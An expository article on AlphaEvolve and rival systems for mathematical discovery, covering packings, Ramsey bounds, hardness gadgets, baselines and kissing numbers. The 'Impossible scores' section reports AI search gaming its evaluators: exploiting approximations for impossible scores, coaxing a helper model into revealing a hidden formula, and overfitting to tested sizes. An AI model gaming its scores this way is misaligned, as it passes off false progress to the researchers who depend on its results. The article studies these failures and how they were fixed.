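AlphaEvolve's breadth is more impressive than any single gain. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but that his team got comparable results in a day or two, even though they weren't experts in many of the fields. On one problem about functions, AlphaEvolve beat the published bound for a few dollars using the cheapest language model.

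### One size or every size

In most of the runs, AlphaEvolve again evolved programs that search for one particular object, such as a packing of 11 cubes. Georgiev and colleagues call this search mode.

In generaliser mode, AlphaEvolve has to write a program that builds a good object for any size *n*, and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes. Coordinates that work only for *n* = 11 are then nearly worthless. One test was the old puzzle of how far a stack of *n* identical blocks can lean over the edge of a table. For blocks of width 1, the answer is

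$$\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots+\tfrac1n\right),$$

which is already more than a whole block for *n* = 4. AlphaEvolve found the general formula after one or two rounds, with a prompt that hid much of the context.

A program found by AlphaEvolve may work well only on the kinds of cases used to score it. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an *n* × *n* grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. A simple pattern uses 2*n* − 2 tiles. When *n* is a perfect square, the minimum is *n* + 2√*n* − 3, so a grid of side 2,025 needs 2,112 tiles instead of 4,048. AlphaEvolve's program produced optimal tilings for perfect squares, the only sizes the evaluator tested, but gave uneven results on other sizes.

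### Eleven cubes in a larger cube

A cube of side 2 holds eight unit cubes and a cube of side 3 holds 27, so 11 fit easily in the larger one. Tilting some of them allows a smaller container. The previous record was a side of 2.912096, and AlphaEvolve reduced it to 2.894531. The container's volume fell from about 24.70 to 24.25, compared with a total volume of 11 for the cubes. Georgiev and colleagues think someone could probably shrink the container slightly further by hand.

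During the search, the evaluator finds the smallest container for each arrangement and adds a penalty for overlaps. The paper gives the score as the container's side plus the total overlap, and lower is better. Taken literally, this formula would score some overlapping arrangements better than valid ones. For example, two unit squares need a square container of side 2 to avoid overlapping. In opposite corners of a container of side 1.9, they overlap in a 0.1 by 0.1 patch, so the score is 1.9 + 0.01 = 1.91, which is better than 2. The actual penalty must have been heavier, since Georgiev and colleagues say they chose it so that no locally optimal arrangement could contain overlaps.

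AlphaEvolve's failed attempts at the kissing problem receive a penalty for overlapping spheres. If the centres of two outer spheres are a distance *d* < 2 apart, the pair adds 2 − *d* to the total penalty.

AlphaEvolve also improved the packings of 11 and 12 hexagons inside a larger hexagon. Johann Schellhorn then refined them and noticed that AlphaEvolve had not made the final construction completely symmetric, although a person might consider that an obvious improvement.

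### From a pattern to a proof

The finite-field Kakeya problem uses a grid like the one for cap sets, but with arithmetic modulo any prime *p* instead of 3. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to find one with as few points as possible.

The 3 × 3 grid has four directions, with three parallel lines in each. If you remove two points, at least one line in each direction remains intact, so seven points are enough. But any three points lie on three different parallel lines in some direction, so removing them breaks every line in that direction. The minimum is therefore seven.

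In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Let *S* be the set of squares modulo *p*, including 0, and let *g* = (*p* − 1)/4. The main part of the construction consists of the points (*x*, *y*, *z*) for which

$$y+z+x^2+g\quad\text{and}\quad y-z+x^2+g$$

both belong to *S*. To see why this works, take a line of points (*t*, *at* + *b*, *ct* + *d*), whose direction depends only on *a* and *c*. On this line the two expressions become

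$$t^2+(a+c)t+(b+d+g)\quad\text{and}\quad t^2+(a-c)t+(b-d+g).$$

You can always choose *b* and *d* so that these equal (*t* + (*a* + *c*)/2)² and (*t* + (*a* − *c*)/2)². Both are then squares for every *t*, so the whole line belongs to the set. Some extra points with *x* = 0 provide the remaining directions.

Counting the points is more laborious, because the extra ones partly coincide with the main part. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived the formula

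$$\tfrac14p^3+\tfrac78p^2-\tfrac18,$$

which gives 53 of the 125 points for *p* = 5. The researchers compared such formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. Another Google system, AlphaProof, then turned the argument into a formal proof for the proof checker Lean.

The mathematical gain is small. The best earlier construction already had the same first two terms, so only the lower-order remainder improved. The full chain of tools worked only in three dimensions. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the actual sizes, so the researchers checked the proof by hand.

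People did more of the work on the related Nikodym problem. In a Nikodym set, every point of the grid has a line through it that lies in the set, except possibly for the point itself. Such sets seem to need almost the whole grid, so the question is how many points you can remove. Tao (2025), in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields*, describes how the answer in three dimensions developed:

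1. AlphaEvolve removed eight curved surfaces, with about 8*p*² points in total.
2. Deep Think generalised this to more surfaces and estimated that about 2*p*² ln *p* points could go, but conceded that its argument was only heuristic.
3. People noticed that removing points at random achieves the same figure and is easy to analyse rigorously.
4. They also saw that quadratic surfaces should do better. A typical line misses a quadratic surface about half the time, compared with about 37% of the time for a surface of high degree.

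Each point lies on about *p*² lines. Removing *k* quadratic surfaces should leave about *p*²/2ᵏ of these lines, so *k* can be as large as about 2 log₂ *p*. Each surface contains about *p*² points, which suggests removing 2*p*² log₂ *p* points, or about 2.89*p*² ln *p*.

But this fails for points on the removed surfaces. A quadratic equation with one solution usually has a second, so most lines through such a point hit the surface again. Tao put some random points back, repaired the remaining failures separately, and proved that about 2.44*p*² ln *p* points can be removed. The figure of 2.89 remained a conjecture. He credits the AI tools with the initial ideas but calls the final proofs "completely human generated".

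AlphaEvolve also exposed a mistake by Georgiev and colleagues, who thought they knew exactly which constants were possible in an inequality about polynomials whose roots add up to zero. The search results suggested that slightly better constants were possible. Georgiev and colleagues had not made full use of the condition on the roots in their analysis. They then conjectured two sharper inequalities, which Tang later proved.

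### Impossible scores

The first problem the team tried involved integrals, which the evaluator approximated. AlphaEvolve eventually proposed highly irregular functions that exploited the approximation and received impossibly high scores.

A problem about triangles in graphs shows how easily this can happen. The edge density of a graph is the proportion of pairs of vertices that are joined, and its triangle density is the proportion of triples that form triangles. Alexander Razborov had already worked out the lowest possible triangle density of a large graph for each edge density. Georgiev and colleagues tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover his curve by producing 100 graphs. They plotted the two densities of each graph as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and rewarded AlphaEvolve for making the area under the lines small. The area soon fell below that under the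 true curve.

The straight lines between points caused the problem. A graph with two equal parts and every possible edge between them has edge density 1/2 and no triangles. With three equal parts, the edge density is 2/3 and the triangle density is 2/9. A straight line between these two points gives a triangle density of 0.111 at the midpoint, edge density 7/12, but the true minimum there is about 0.119. The curve of true minimums bulges above the line, and AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible.

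To fix this, the researchers drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right. Removing edges never creates triangles, and adding edges raises the triangle density at most three times as fast as the edge density, so the true curve never rises above any of these lines. The area under all of them therefore can't be smaller than the area under the true curve. With this area as the score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct answer. The researchers could detect the mistake because they already knew the answer, but on an open problem the same flaw might have looked like a new record.

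In another experiment, the evolved programs had to identify a hidden function and could send questions to a cheap language model that had been given the function. The best programs became good at phrasing questions that got the model to output the formula. The researchers then restricted the model to yes-or-no answers, but it often got those wrong.

### What expert hints changed

A difference basis for *n* is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference basis for 6. Mathematicians measure its efficiency by the square of its size divided by *n*, here 16/6 or about 2.667, and lower is better. The record was 2.6571, from 128 numbers whose differences cover everything up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve could not beat it until the researchers gave it code for Singer difference sets, a classical construction, after which it reached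 2.6390.

Hints also helped when they contained much less:

- **A general idea.** One problem asks for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the sum of the terms at positions *d*, 2*d*, 3*d* and so on never goes beyond 2 in either direction, whatever *d* is and wherever you stop. AlphaEvolve reached a length of about 200 without help and 380 when told to try sequences with a multiplicative pattern. The maximum is 1,160.
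- **A guess about the shape.** For choosing points in a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle, the record was 110 points. Its discoverers suspected that 112 was possible but had failed to find such a set after months of attempts. Told to expect near-symmetry and points close to the edge, AlphaEvolve found one in a few days.
- **Only a target.** In a two-dimensional version of the Nikodym problem, AlphaEvolve did much better after the researchers told it what size was possible, without saying how to achieve it.

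Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when an expert on the problem used it. The tally of 23, 36 and eight therefore partly reflects the prompt writers' knowledge of the problems.

### Ramsey numbers

In any group of six people, there are three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Any one person in the group either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three of them. Suppose the person knows three. If two of those three know each other, they form a trio of acquaintances with the first person, and otherwise the three are all strangers. The other case works the same way. Five people are not enough, because they could sit in a circle and each know only their two neighbours.

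This shows that the Ramsey number *R*(3, 3) is 6. In general, *R*(*r*, *s*) is the smallest *n* for which every graph with *n* vertices contains *r* vertices that are all joined to one another or *s* vertices with no edges between them. If some graph with *n* vertices contains neither, then *R*(*r*, *s*) is at least *n* + 1.

Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to raise nine lower bounds:

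| Ramsey number | Old lower bound | New lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| *R*(3, 13) | 60 | 61 |
| *R*(3, 18) | 99 | 100 |
| *R*(4, 13) | 138 | 139 |
| *R*(4, 14) | 147 | 148 |
| *R*(4, 15) | 158 | 159 |
| *R*(4, 16) | 170 | 174 |
| *R*(4, 18) | 205 | 209 |
| *R*(4, 19) | 213 | 219 |
| *R*(4, 20) | 234 | 237 |

The starting program returned an empty graph. Each evolved program had to return a valid graph, which earned one point per vertex. The points were doubled if the graph equalled the record size and quadrupled if it beat the record. The program could also return a larger, invalid graph for a bonus of up to half a point. The bonus was higher when this graph contained fewer forbidden groups, which helped distinguish near misses from attempts that were far from valid.

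For *R*(3, 13), the evolved search first arranges vertices in a circle and joins two of them if their distance around the circle is on a chosen list. The five people in the circle are a small example. It then adds vertices one at a time. A new vertex must be joined to at least one member of every set of 12 mutually unjoined vertices, or it would complete a set of 13. But no two of its neighbours may be joined, or they would form a triangle with it. The program resolves these conflicts by simulated annealing, a kind of local search that sometimes accepts a worse graph to escape a local optimum.

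Nagda and colleagues stress that a single method produced all the results, whereas earlier records came from many specialised searches. The outer loop is the same throughout, but the programs it evolves are specialised too, and a program that works for one Ramsey number does not seem to work for others. Some also start from the same algebraic graphs as earlier human-designed searches. For *R*(3, 3) and *R*(3, 4), AlphaEvolve reproduced graphs the language model had memorised.

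### Graphs that strengthen hardness results

The same three researchers had already used AlphaEvolve to find graphs that help prove results about other problems. Finding the best solution to many optimisation problems is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for one of them would also efficiently solve many other problems that most experts consider intractable. A hardness-of-approximation result shows that even getting within a certain factor of the best solution is NP-hard.

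Such proofs often translate a problem already known to be hard into another one, replacing each of its conditions with a small structure called a gadget. A standard gadget replaces the condition "*x*₁, *x*₂ or *x*₃ is true" with ten simpler ones, using a helper variable *z*:

- *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and *z* are true (four conditions).
- No two of the *x*'s are both true (one condition for each of the three pairs).
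- *xᵢ* is true or *z* is false (one condition for each *i*).

If at least one of the three *x*s is true, you can choose *z* so that seven of the ten conditions hold, but if all three are false, at most six can hold. Anyone who could reliably tell these cases apart across a large system could solve the original problem. A gadget that separates the cases more widely, relative to its size, gives a stronger hardness result.

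In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (the two papers share a main title), Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) found a new gadget for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee a trip within a factor of 111/110 of the shortest (about 0.91% longer), improving on 117/116 (0.86%). The best efficient algorithm guarantees a factor just below 1.5, so most of the gap between the two bounds remains.

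They also improved the hardness result for MAX-4-CUT, which asks how to divide a graph's vertices into four groups so that as many edges as possible run between groups. They lowered the hardness factor from 0.9883 to 0.987, and a lower factor is a stronger result. The two fractions in their theorem, 0.9238 and 0.9349, have a ratio of about 0.988, so the improvement may be smaller than stated. For three groups, they beat earlier gadget-based results but not the overall record.

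Checking the largest gadget by brute force requires trying 4¹⁹ (about 275 billion) assignments, so the researchers also had AlphaEvolve evolve the checker, which made it about 10,000 times faster. Because an incorrect checker can run even faster, they tested candidates on sample problems, had another language model judge the code, and inspected the results themselves. They then confirmed the final gadgets with the original brute-force method, so the theorems do not depend on the fast checkers.

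Another result concerns random graphs in which every vertex has four neighbours. The problem is to find the lowest upper limit that an efficient algorithm can prove on the share of edges running between two groups when the vertices are divided. Dmitriy Kunisky and Xifan Yu had conjectured that certain highly uniform graphs, called Ramanujan graphs, restrict what such an algorithm can prove. AlphaEvolve found one in which 113 of every 124 edges (91.1%) can run between the groups, compared with 87.5% for their best example. Nagda and colleagues proved by hand that an efficient algorithm can guarantee a limit of 91.6%, so if the conjecture is true, the lowest provable limit is between 91.1% and 91.6%.

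Finding the best division of a large graph is slow, so AlphaEvolve searched for the graph and the division together. The evaluator then only had to check the graph and count the edges between the groups. For a related problem, this approach produced a graph with 163 vertices, while earlier examples had at most 12.

### Overtaken records and failures

Later work improved on several of AlphaEvolve's results in the 67-problem study. On a problem comparing how many different sums and differences two sets of numbers can produce, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 1.14465 to 1.1584, and mathematicians then reached 1.173077 with methods closer to the original construction. On a problem about functions, AlphaEvolve raised the bound from 0.88922 to 0.8962, and Boyer and Li independently reached 0.901564 with gradient methods. A longer AlphaEvolve run, which also came to use gradients, then reached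 0.961.

AlphaEvolve sometimes failed to find constructions that people already knew. For another problem about sums and differences, the best example is a high-dimensional simplex (a generalised triangle), which gives a bound of 1.2715. Without hints, AlphaEvolve did not find it within a few hours and reached only about 1.21.

AlphaEvolve also found no counterexamples to several famous conjectures, possibly because the conjectures are true. In Google DeepMind (2026), Tao says that such quick tests improve mathematicians' intuition and make it easier to find rigorous proofs. One test asked how many infinitely long cylinders of the same radius can all touch one another. AlphaEvolve reduced the error to about 10⁻²³ in two hours for seven cylinders, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but could not get it below 0.003 for eight. This suggests, but does not prove, that seven is the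 maximum.

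## Open platforms, standard solvers and simple baselines on the same problems

Other groups have worked on the same problems as AlphaEvolve with very different tools, including a public website for AI agents, commercial optimisation software and repeated requests to a language model. On some problems the simpler tools did just as well, so AlphaEvolve's records alone don't show how many of its components it needed.

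### EinsteinArena

On 19 March 2026, the company Together AI and researchers at Stanford University launched EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents work on mathematical problems in public. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each problem has an evaluator, a leaderboard and a discussion board. An agent can download the evaluator and the best solutions so far, improve one of them on its own computer and submit the result. It can also post what it tried, including failures. To take first place, it must beat the leader by a set minimum, so that rounding differences don't count as progress.

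Anyone can enter an agent, choose its model and stay anonymous, and Together AI also runs agents of its own. The leaderboard therefore can't show how much the people behind an agent contributed. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) describes a student who gave Claude suggestions and let it write the code, and the two found a new bound for an inequality about functions.

The platform's best-known result is in dimension 11, where AlphaEvolve had reached 593 spheres. The agents had to place 594. As in AlphaEvolve's runs, the score was the total overlap between spheres. They got there in four steps:

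1. Agents called CHRONOS and Gradient reduced the overlap to about 0.156, and then several agents made only small gains.
2. On 8 April, alpha_omega_agents submitted a very different arrangement with an overlap of 0.0119.
3. Several agents refined it. KawaiiCorgi made the most progress by treating contacts between spheres as equations. If the centres are at distance 2 from the origin, two outer spheres touch when the inner product of their centres is exactly 2. A standard least-squares method then cut the overlap from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰.
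4. KawaiiCorgi noticed that most of the inner products were almost whole numbers and rounded them, which removed the overlap completely.

Ordinary computer arithmetic could not check such tiny overlaps, so the platform's team upgraded the evaluator overnight. It now calculates to 80 digits and uses exact arithmetic for whole-number submissions. The last step still mattered, because a configuration with any overlap, even 10⁻⁵⁰, proves nothing about the kissing number.

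The other ten spheres were less of a community effort. Once agents on the platform had reached 594, Bianchi and colleagues write, "we had agents build on their result". The rounding method soon gave 600. All the arrangements from 594 to 600 shared 496 points (unrelated to PackingStar's 496 Leech vectors). An agent kept these points, looked for better ones to add to them, and reached 604.

### The 604 points

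This arrangement is simple enough to write down. Number the 11 coordinates from 0 to 10 and divide the first eight into four pairs. The shared 496 points are:

- 16 points with ±2 in one of the first eight coordinates and zeros elsewhere.
- 480 points with ±1 in four coordinates and zeros elsewhere. There are 30 choices of the four positions, each with all 16 sign patterns. Six choices consist of two whole pairs. The other 24 take three positions from three different pairs, plus one of the last three coordinates.

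The other 108 points use three perpendicular unit vectors in the last three coordinates:

$$u_1=\tfrac13(2,1,2),\qquad u_2=\tfrac13(2,-2,-1),\qquad u_3=\tfrac13(1,2,-2).$$

Of these points, 96 have ±1 in both coordinates of a pair and ±√2*uⱼ* in the last three coordinates. The final 12 are √2(±*uᵢ* ± *uⱼ*) with *i* ≠ *j*.

Every point has squared length 4, so the inner product of any two must be at most 2. The largest inner product involving √2 is between one of the 96 points and a point with ±1 in one of the last three coordinates. These two points share at most one nonzero position among the first eight coordinates, which contributes at most 1. The last three coordinates contribute at most √2 × 2/3, about 0.94, because no entry of *u*₁, *u*₂ or *u*₃ is larger than 2/3. The total is therefore at most 1.94, just under the limit. If the ordinary coordinate axes replaced the three tilted vectors,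 the total could reach 2.41 and the spheres would overlap.

A mathematician can learn more from this than from AlphaEvolve's irregular list of 593 points. Yang and colleagues report that the Station, another multi-agent system, later produced exact 604-point configurations and theorems about their structure.

### Eleven new best solutions

Bianchi and colleagues count 11 results "better than any previous human or AI solutions". Several of the others don't fit that description:

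- **The prime number theorem.** Agents raised a score from 0.92129 to 0.99490. The score is meant to be a lower bound on a limit that mathematicians have known to be exactly 1 since 1896. The evaluator also tests a required condition only at 10 million random points. Bianchi and colleagues themselves say that people have much better solutions to this problem.
- **Edges and triangles in graphs.** Razborov had already found the exact curve, so the agents improved only an approximation to a known answer.
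- **Packing 21 circles in a rectangle.** The agents' total radius was 2.365832255. FICO, the company that makes the Xpress optimisation software, reports 2.36583237, from tests that the Zuse Institute Berlin dates to within weeks of AlphaEvolve's announcement.
- **Spacing 16 points evenly in the plane.** The agents reached 12.88923 for the squared ratio of the largest distance to the smallest. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, had published the same figure in February, before the platform opened.

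Together AI's April announcement also listed 11 problems, but two of them differ from those in the paper. Some of the remaining gains are tiny. On the problem of spreading 50 points over a sphere, the smallest distance between points rose from 0.5134719 to 0.5134721. The kissing arrangement is by far the strongest result, and it doesn't depend on any evaluator because it is described exactly.

### Twenty-six circles in a square

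Many groups have tested their systems on one small problem, which is to place 26 circles of any sizes in a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A 5 × 5 grid of circles with radius 0.1 gives 2.5, and adding a small circle in one of the gaps brings the total to about 2.541. AlphaEvolve raised the best published value from 2.634 to 2.635863.

A standard solver needs only a description of the problem. The 78 unknowns are the centre (*x*, *y*) and radius *r* of each circle. A circle lies inside the square if *x* and *y* are between *r* and 1 − *r*. Two circles don't overlap if the distance between their centres is at least the sum of their radii.

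The software improves many starting arrangements by local search. It also divides the range of possible solutions and discards parts that provably contain nothing better. FICO's solver reached 2.635916, and FICO says the model takes only a few minutes to run. The Zuse Institute Berlin, which took part in the tests, published the coordinates with output confirming that the circles are disjoint and inside the square.

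Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, used solvers in the same way to beat AlphaEvolve at packing 32 circles and at packing 11 and 12 hexagons. Their largest gains were on hexagons, which can rotate and have much more complicated constraints. They suggest that solvers become more competitive as problems become more constrained.

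FICO's announcement says that its approach, unlike AlphaEvolve's, can prove a solution optimal or bound its distance from the optimum. That advantage is weak here. The circles' total area is at most 1, so the squares of the radii add up to at most 1/π. For 26 circles this gives

$$\Bigl(\sum r_i\Bigr)^2\le 26\sum r_i^2\le\frac{26}{\pi},$$

so the sum of the radii is at most about 2.877. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, added this area condition to their model because the solvers' own upper bounds were even weaker. They say that optimality proofs for this kind of packing exist only in trivial cases.

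Several open systems follow AlphaEvolve's design more closely. OpenEvolve is an open-source imitation, and ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, is designed to need fewer programs. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) and TTT-Discover also train the language model while it works on the problem. TTT-Discover makes 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds and updates the model after every round (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Discover at Test Time*). The update weights each attempt in proportion to *e*^(β*R*), where *R* is the attempt's reward and β controls how strongly the training favours the best attempts, so one excellent program can count for more than many good ones.

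*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) describes the simplest of the later systems. Hill Sampling repeatedly asks a fixed model for a batch of edits to the best program so far, and keeps the best result if it is at least as good as that program.

| System | Date | Sum of radii | Published cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | May 2025 | 2.635863 | none |
| FICO Xpress | 2025 | 2.635916 | a few minutes |
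| ShinkaEvolve | September 2025 | 2.63598 | about $12 |
| ThetaEvolve | November 2025 | 2.635983 | – |
| TTT-Discover | January 2026 | 2.635983 | about $500 for a typical run |
| OpenEvolve, run by Gideoni and colleagues | February 2026 | 2.541 | 300 generations |
| Hill Sampling | September 2026 | 2.635983 | 4.5 hours on eight GPUs |

AlphaEvolve's value is within 0.005% of the best. ThetaEvolve and Hill Sampling differ by less than one part in 100 million, so they probably found the same arrangement and polished it to different degrees. Hill Sampling's "state of the art" on this problem therefore says little about which search is better. (Bianchi and colleagues credit AlphaEvolve with 2.635983085, perhaps from a later run, and no agent on their platform had beaten it by May 2026.)

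OpenEvolve's score of 2.541 is no better than the grid with one small circle in a gap. The score may reflect the particular run, since OpenEvolve failed to run on three of the nine problems Gideoni and colleagues tried.

*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) describes runs in which the model wrote two kinds of program. Some only placed equal circles in rows and reached at most about 89% of AlphaEvolve's score. Others started from those rows, then called an optimiser from SciPy, a free scientific library, and came close to 100%. Every run that finished above 99% relied on such a call. Berthold and colleagues report that an OpenEvolve program for the same problem also ended up using SciPy. Much of the evolution on this test thus consists of discovering that a solver would help, whereas someone using Xpress starts with a solver.

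Human hints in the prompt can shorten even that step. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt includes a recommendation to use SciPy's optimisers and a suggestion to put larger circles near the centre. ThetaEvolve's prompt, adapted from OpenEvolve, includes the hints that circles often form hexagonal patterns and that perfect symmetry may not be best.

New records can still be set cheaply on less-studied versions of the problem. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports 10 new best packings of 101 to 114 circles, found at a total cost of $28. The public database that tracks these packings accepted them.

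### How much a simple baseline can do

Gideoni and colleagues tested whether code evolution, the type of method AlphaEvolve uses, beats much simpler uses of a language model. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two baselines on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems.

The first baseline, independent sampling, uses the model to generate 2,000 programs from scratch and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates 20 programs at a time, using a prompt that includes three programs from the previous batch and their scores. These three are chosen at random from the programs that ran successfully, so good programs are no more likely to be included than bad ones. The process restarts after ten batches.

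All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same basic prompts, with a budget of $20 per problem. Five of the nine problems show the range of results:

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spacing 16 points | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
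| Largest smallest triangle, 11 points | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number, dimension 11 | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve on four. The baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

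Changing the problem's formulation made a bigger difference than changing the search. One of the nine problems is to find how close to the origin a function and its Fourier transform can both stop taking negative values. AlphaEvolve and all three tested methods improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by adjusting a function built from four standard polynomials. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical trouble. With this change, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly twenty times as large as the first. People had chosen the original formulation, and none of the systems could change it.

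They also made a search space smaller. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods again got the same result. (The paper gives it as 2.514, but the grid with a small circle in a gap meets this condition and reaches 2.541, so two digits are probably the wrong way round.)

Prompts affected the results too. ShinkaEvolve reached its best circle packing in all three runs with its default prompt but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. The default prompt made both baselines worse, perhaps because its writers had tailored it to ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. A comparison in which each system uses its own prompt may therefore reflect differences in the prompts as much as in the search methods.

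These findings have limits. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger, so the comparison with it is not controlled. On the kissing number, the problem closest to PackingStar's, every method with a $20 budget fell far short. A result of 438 spheres compares with 593 for AlphaEvolve and a current record of 604. Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold at larger budgets but have not shown this for kissing numbers.

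Beck and colleagues' later results support the case for simple methods but show that selection matters. On circle packing, Hill Sampling did better than repeatedly editing the original program, and the only difference is that it builds on the best program found so far. This agrees with AlphaEvolve's ablation, in which removing evolution made the results worse. Beck and colleagues also trained the model during the search, which raised the average score but not the best one.

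The effect of the prompt varied by problem. Hill Sampling reached the same best circle packing without hints or starting code, but removing the starting code made its results much worse on a problem about overlapping functions posed by Paul Erdős. With the code, Hill Sampling beat AlphaEvolve on that problem. TTT-Discover's result was better still, so training may help there, but TTT-Discover also used a much larger model, so the cause is hard to identify. On sums and differences of sets, Hill Sampling reached 1.1095, less than independent sampling with a stronger model.

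### No such test of PackingStar

Nobody appears to have published a comparable baseline for PackingStar. Ma and colleagues report an ablation of its Corrector, the player that corrects entries in the table of cosines, but this compares the system only with a reduced version of itself. The closest outside work is *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31*, in which Takhanov and Yun used ordinary optimisation and geometric adjustments to add one to four spheres in each dimension. But they started from PackingStar's configurations, so their work doesn't show what ordinary methods could have found without it.

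A fair baseline would give standard software the same information as PackingStar. One task would be to find as many Leech vectors as possible with pairwise cosines of at most 1/4. Many programs exist for this type of problem, called maximum clique, which involves finding the largest set of points in a graph that are all joined to one another. The 2016 computer search found 488 vectors, but nobody has reported what current clique software finds with PackingStar's computing budget.

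The other task would be to divide the 126 points in seven dimensions into 42 triangles, a division that produced most of the gain in dimension 31. Each point belongs to 16 suitable triangles, so there are 126 × 16 / 3 = 672 candidates, and the chosen triangles must cover every point exactly once. Sudoku puzzles have the same mathematical form. With so few candidates, a standard solver might well find a division without machine learning.

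## Kissing number records set by mathematicians and by ordinary computer search

Mathematicians have improved kissing numbers in other dimensions by other methods, and in 2026 some also started from PackingStar's configurations. The earlier results came from people studying symmetry and error-correcting codes. The later ones are harder to compare with AI systems, because a language model had often found part of the construction or written the search program, even when the search itself was ordinary.

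### Orbits of symmetry groups

There are 384 ways to reorder the coordinates of a four-dimensional vector and change their signs. Applying these symmetries to (1, 1, 0, 0) produces only 24 different vectors, called its orbit, because 16 of the symmetries leave it unchanged. The orbit is an optimal kissing configuration in four dimensions. To check that it is a kissing configuration, we only need to compare (1, 1, 0, 0) with the other 23 vectors, since any vector in the orbit can be moved to (1, 1, 0, 0) by a symmetry that maps the orbit to itself. The largest inner product is 1, half the squared length, which is the most a kissing configuration allows.

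Most starting vectors fail. The orbit of (4, 3, 2, 1), for example, has 384 vectors, which are far too crowded. Mikhail Ganzhinov's *Highly symmetric lines* (2022) considers only vectors that a subgroup of the symmetries singles out. In the example, the subgroup has 16 symmetries, and the only vectors they all leave unchanged are multiples of (1, 1, 0, 0). (Ganzhinov also allows symmetries that reverse the vector, which gives more candidates.) So each suitable choice of a group and a subgroup leaves one line to try instead of a continuous range of directions.

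In 14 dimensions, this method produced sets of 56, 126 and 1,512 vectors. The largest fell short of the previous record of 1,606, so Ganzhinov tried to add vectors in its gaps. Adding two sets of 126 brought the total to 1,764, and his final configuration has 1,932. He also raised the bound from 500 to 510 in dimension 10 and from 582 to 592 in dimension 11. He chose the symmetry condition, and the rest is algebra on particular groups rather than a search over coordinates.

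HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, a university news item from October 2025, presents Ganzhinov's bounds in three dimensions as a win over AlphaEvolve, which had improved the bound in only one of them. Ganzhinov's preprint, however, came out three years before AlphaEvolve. He told his university that the bound in dimension 11 could go well beyond 600, and the agents on EinsteinArena reached 604 the following year.

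### Odd numbers of minus signs

In dimensions 17 to 21, slices of the Leech lattice had held the records since 1967. Henry Cohn told Quanta Magazine that the lattice "cast a huge shadow" on the problem, because nobody could find anything better even though mathematicians suspected slices were the wrong approach. Cohn and Li improved on these records by changing some signs.

In dimension 19, their construction uses 78 sets of eight coordinates, no two of which share more than four. The sets come from the Golay code, the error-correcting code behind the Leech lattice. The old configuration consists of:

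- 684 vectors with two coordinates equal to ±2 and the rest zero.
- 9,984 vectors with ±1 in the eight coordinates of one set, zeros elsewhere, and an even number of minus signs. Each set allows 128 sign patterns.

Every vector has squared length 8, so the inner product of two different vectors must be at most 4. Two vectors on different sets share at most four nonzero coordinates, so their inner product is at most 4. Two vectors on the same set differ in at least two signs, so their inner product is at most 6 − 2 = 4. The other pairs are as easy to check. The construction has 10,668 vectors, the same number as the Leech slice.

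Cohn and Li asked what would happen with an odd number of minus signs. The same argument applies, so the total is still 10,668. But now there is room for a vector with all 19 coordinates equal to √(8/19), about 0.649. Every vector of the second kind has at least one minus sign, so its inner product with the new vector is at most

$$(7-1)\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{19}}\approx 3.89.$$

In the even version, some vectors have no minus signs, and the inner product would be 8 × 0.649, or about 5.19.

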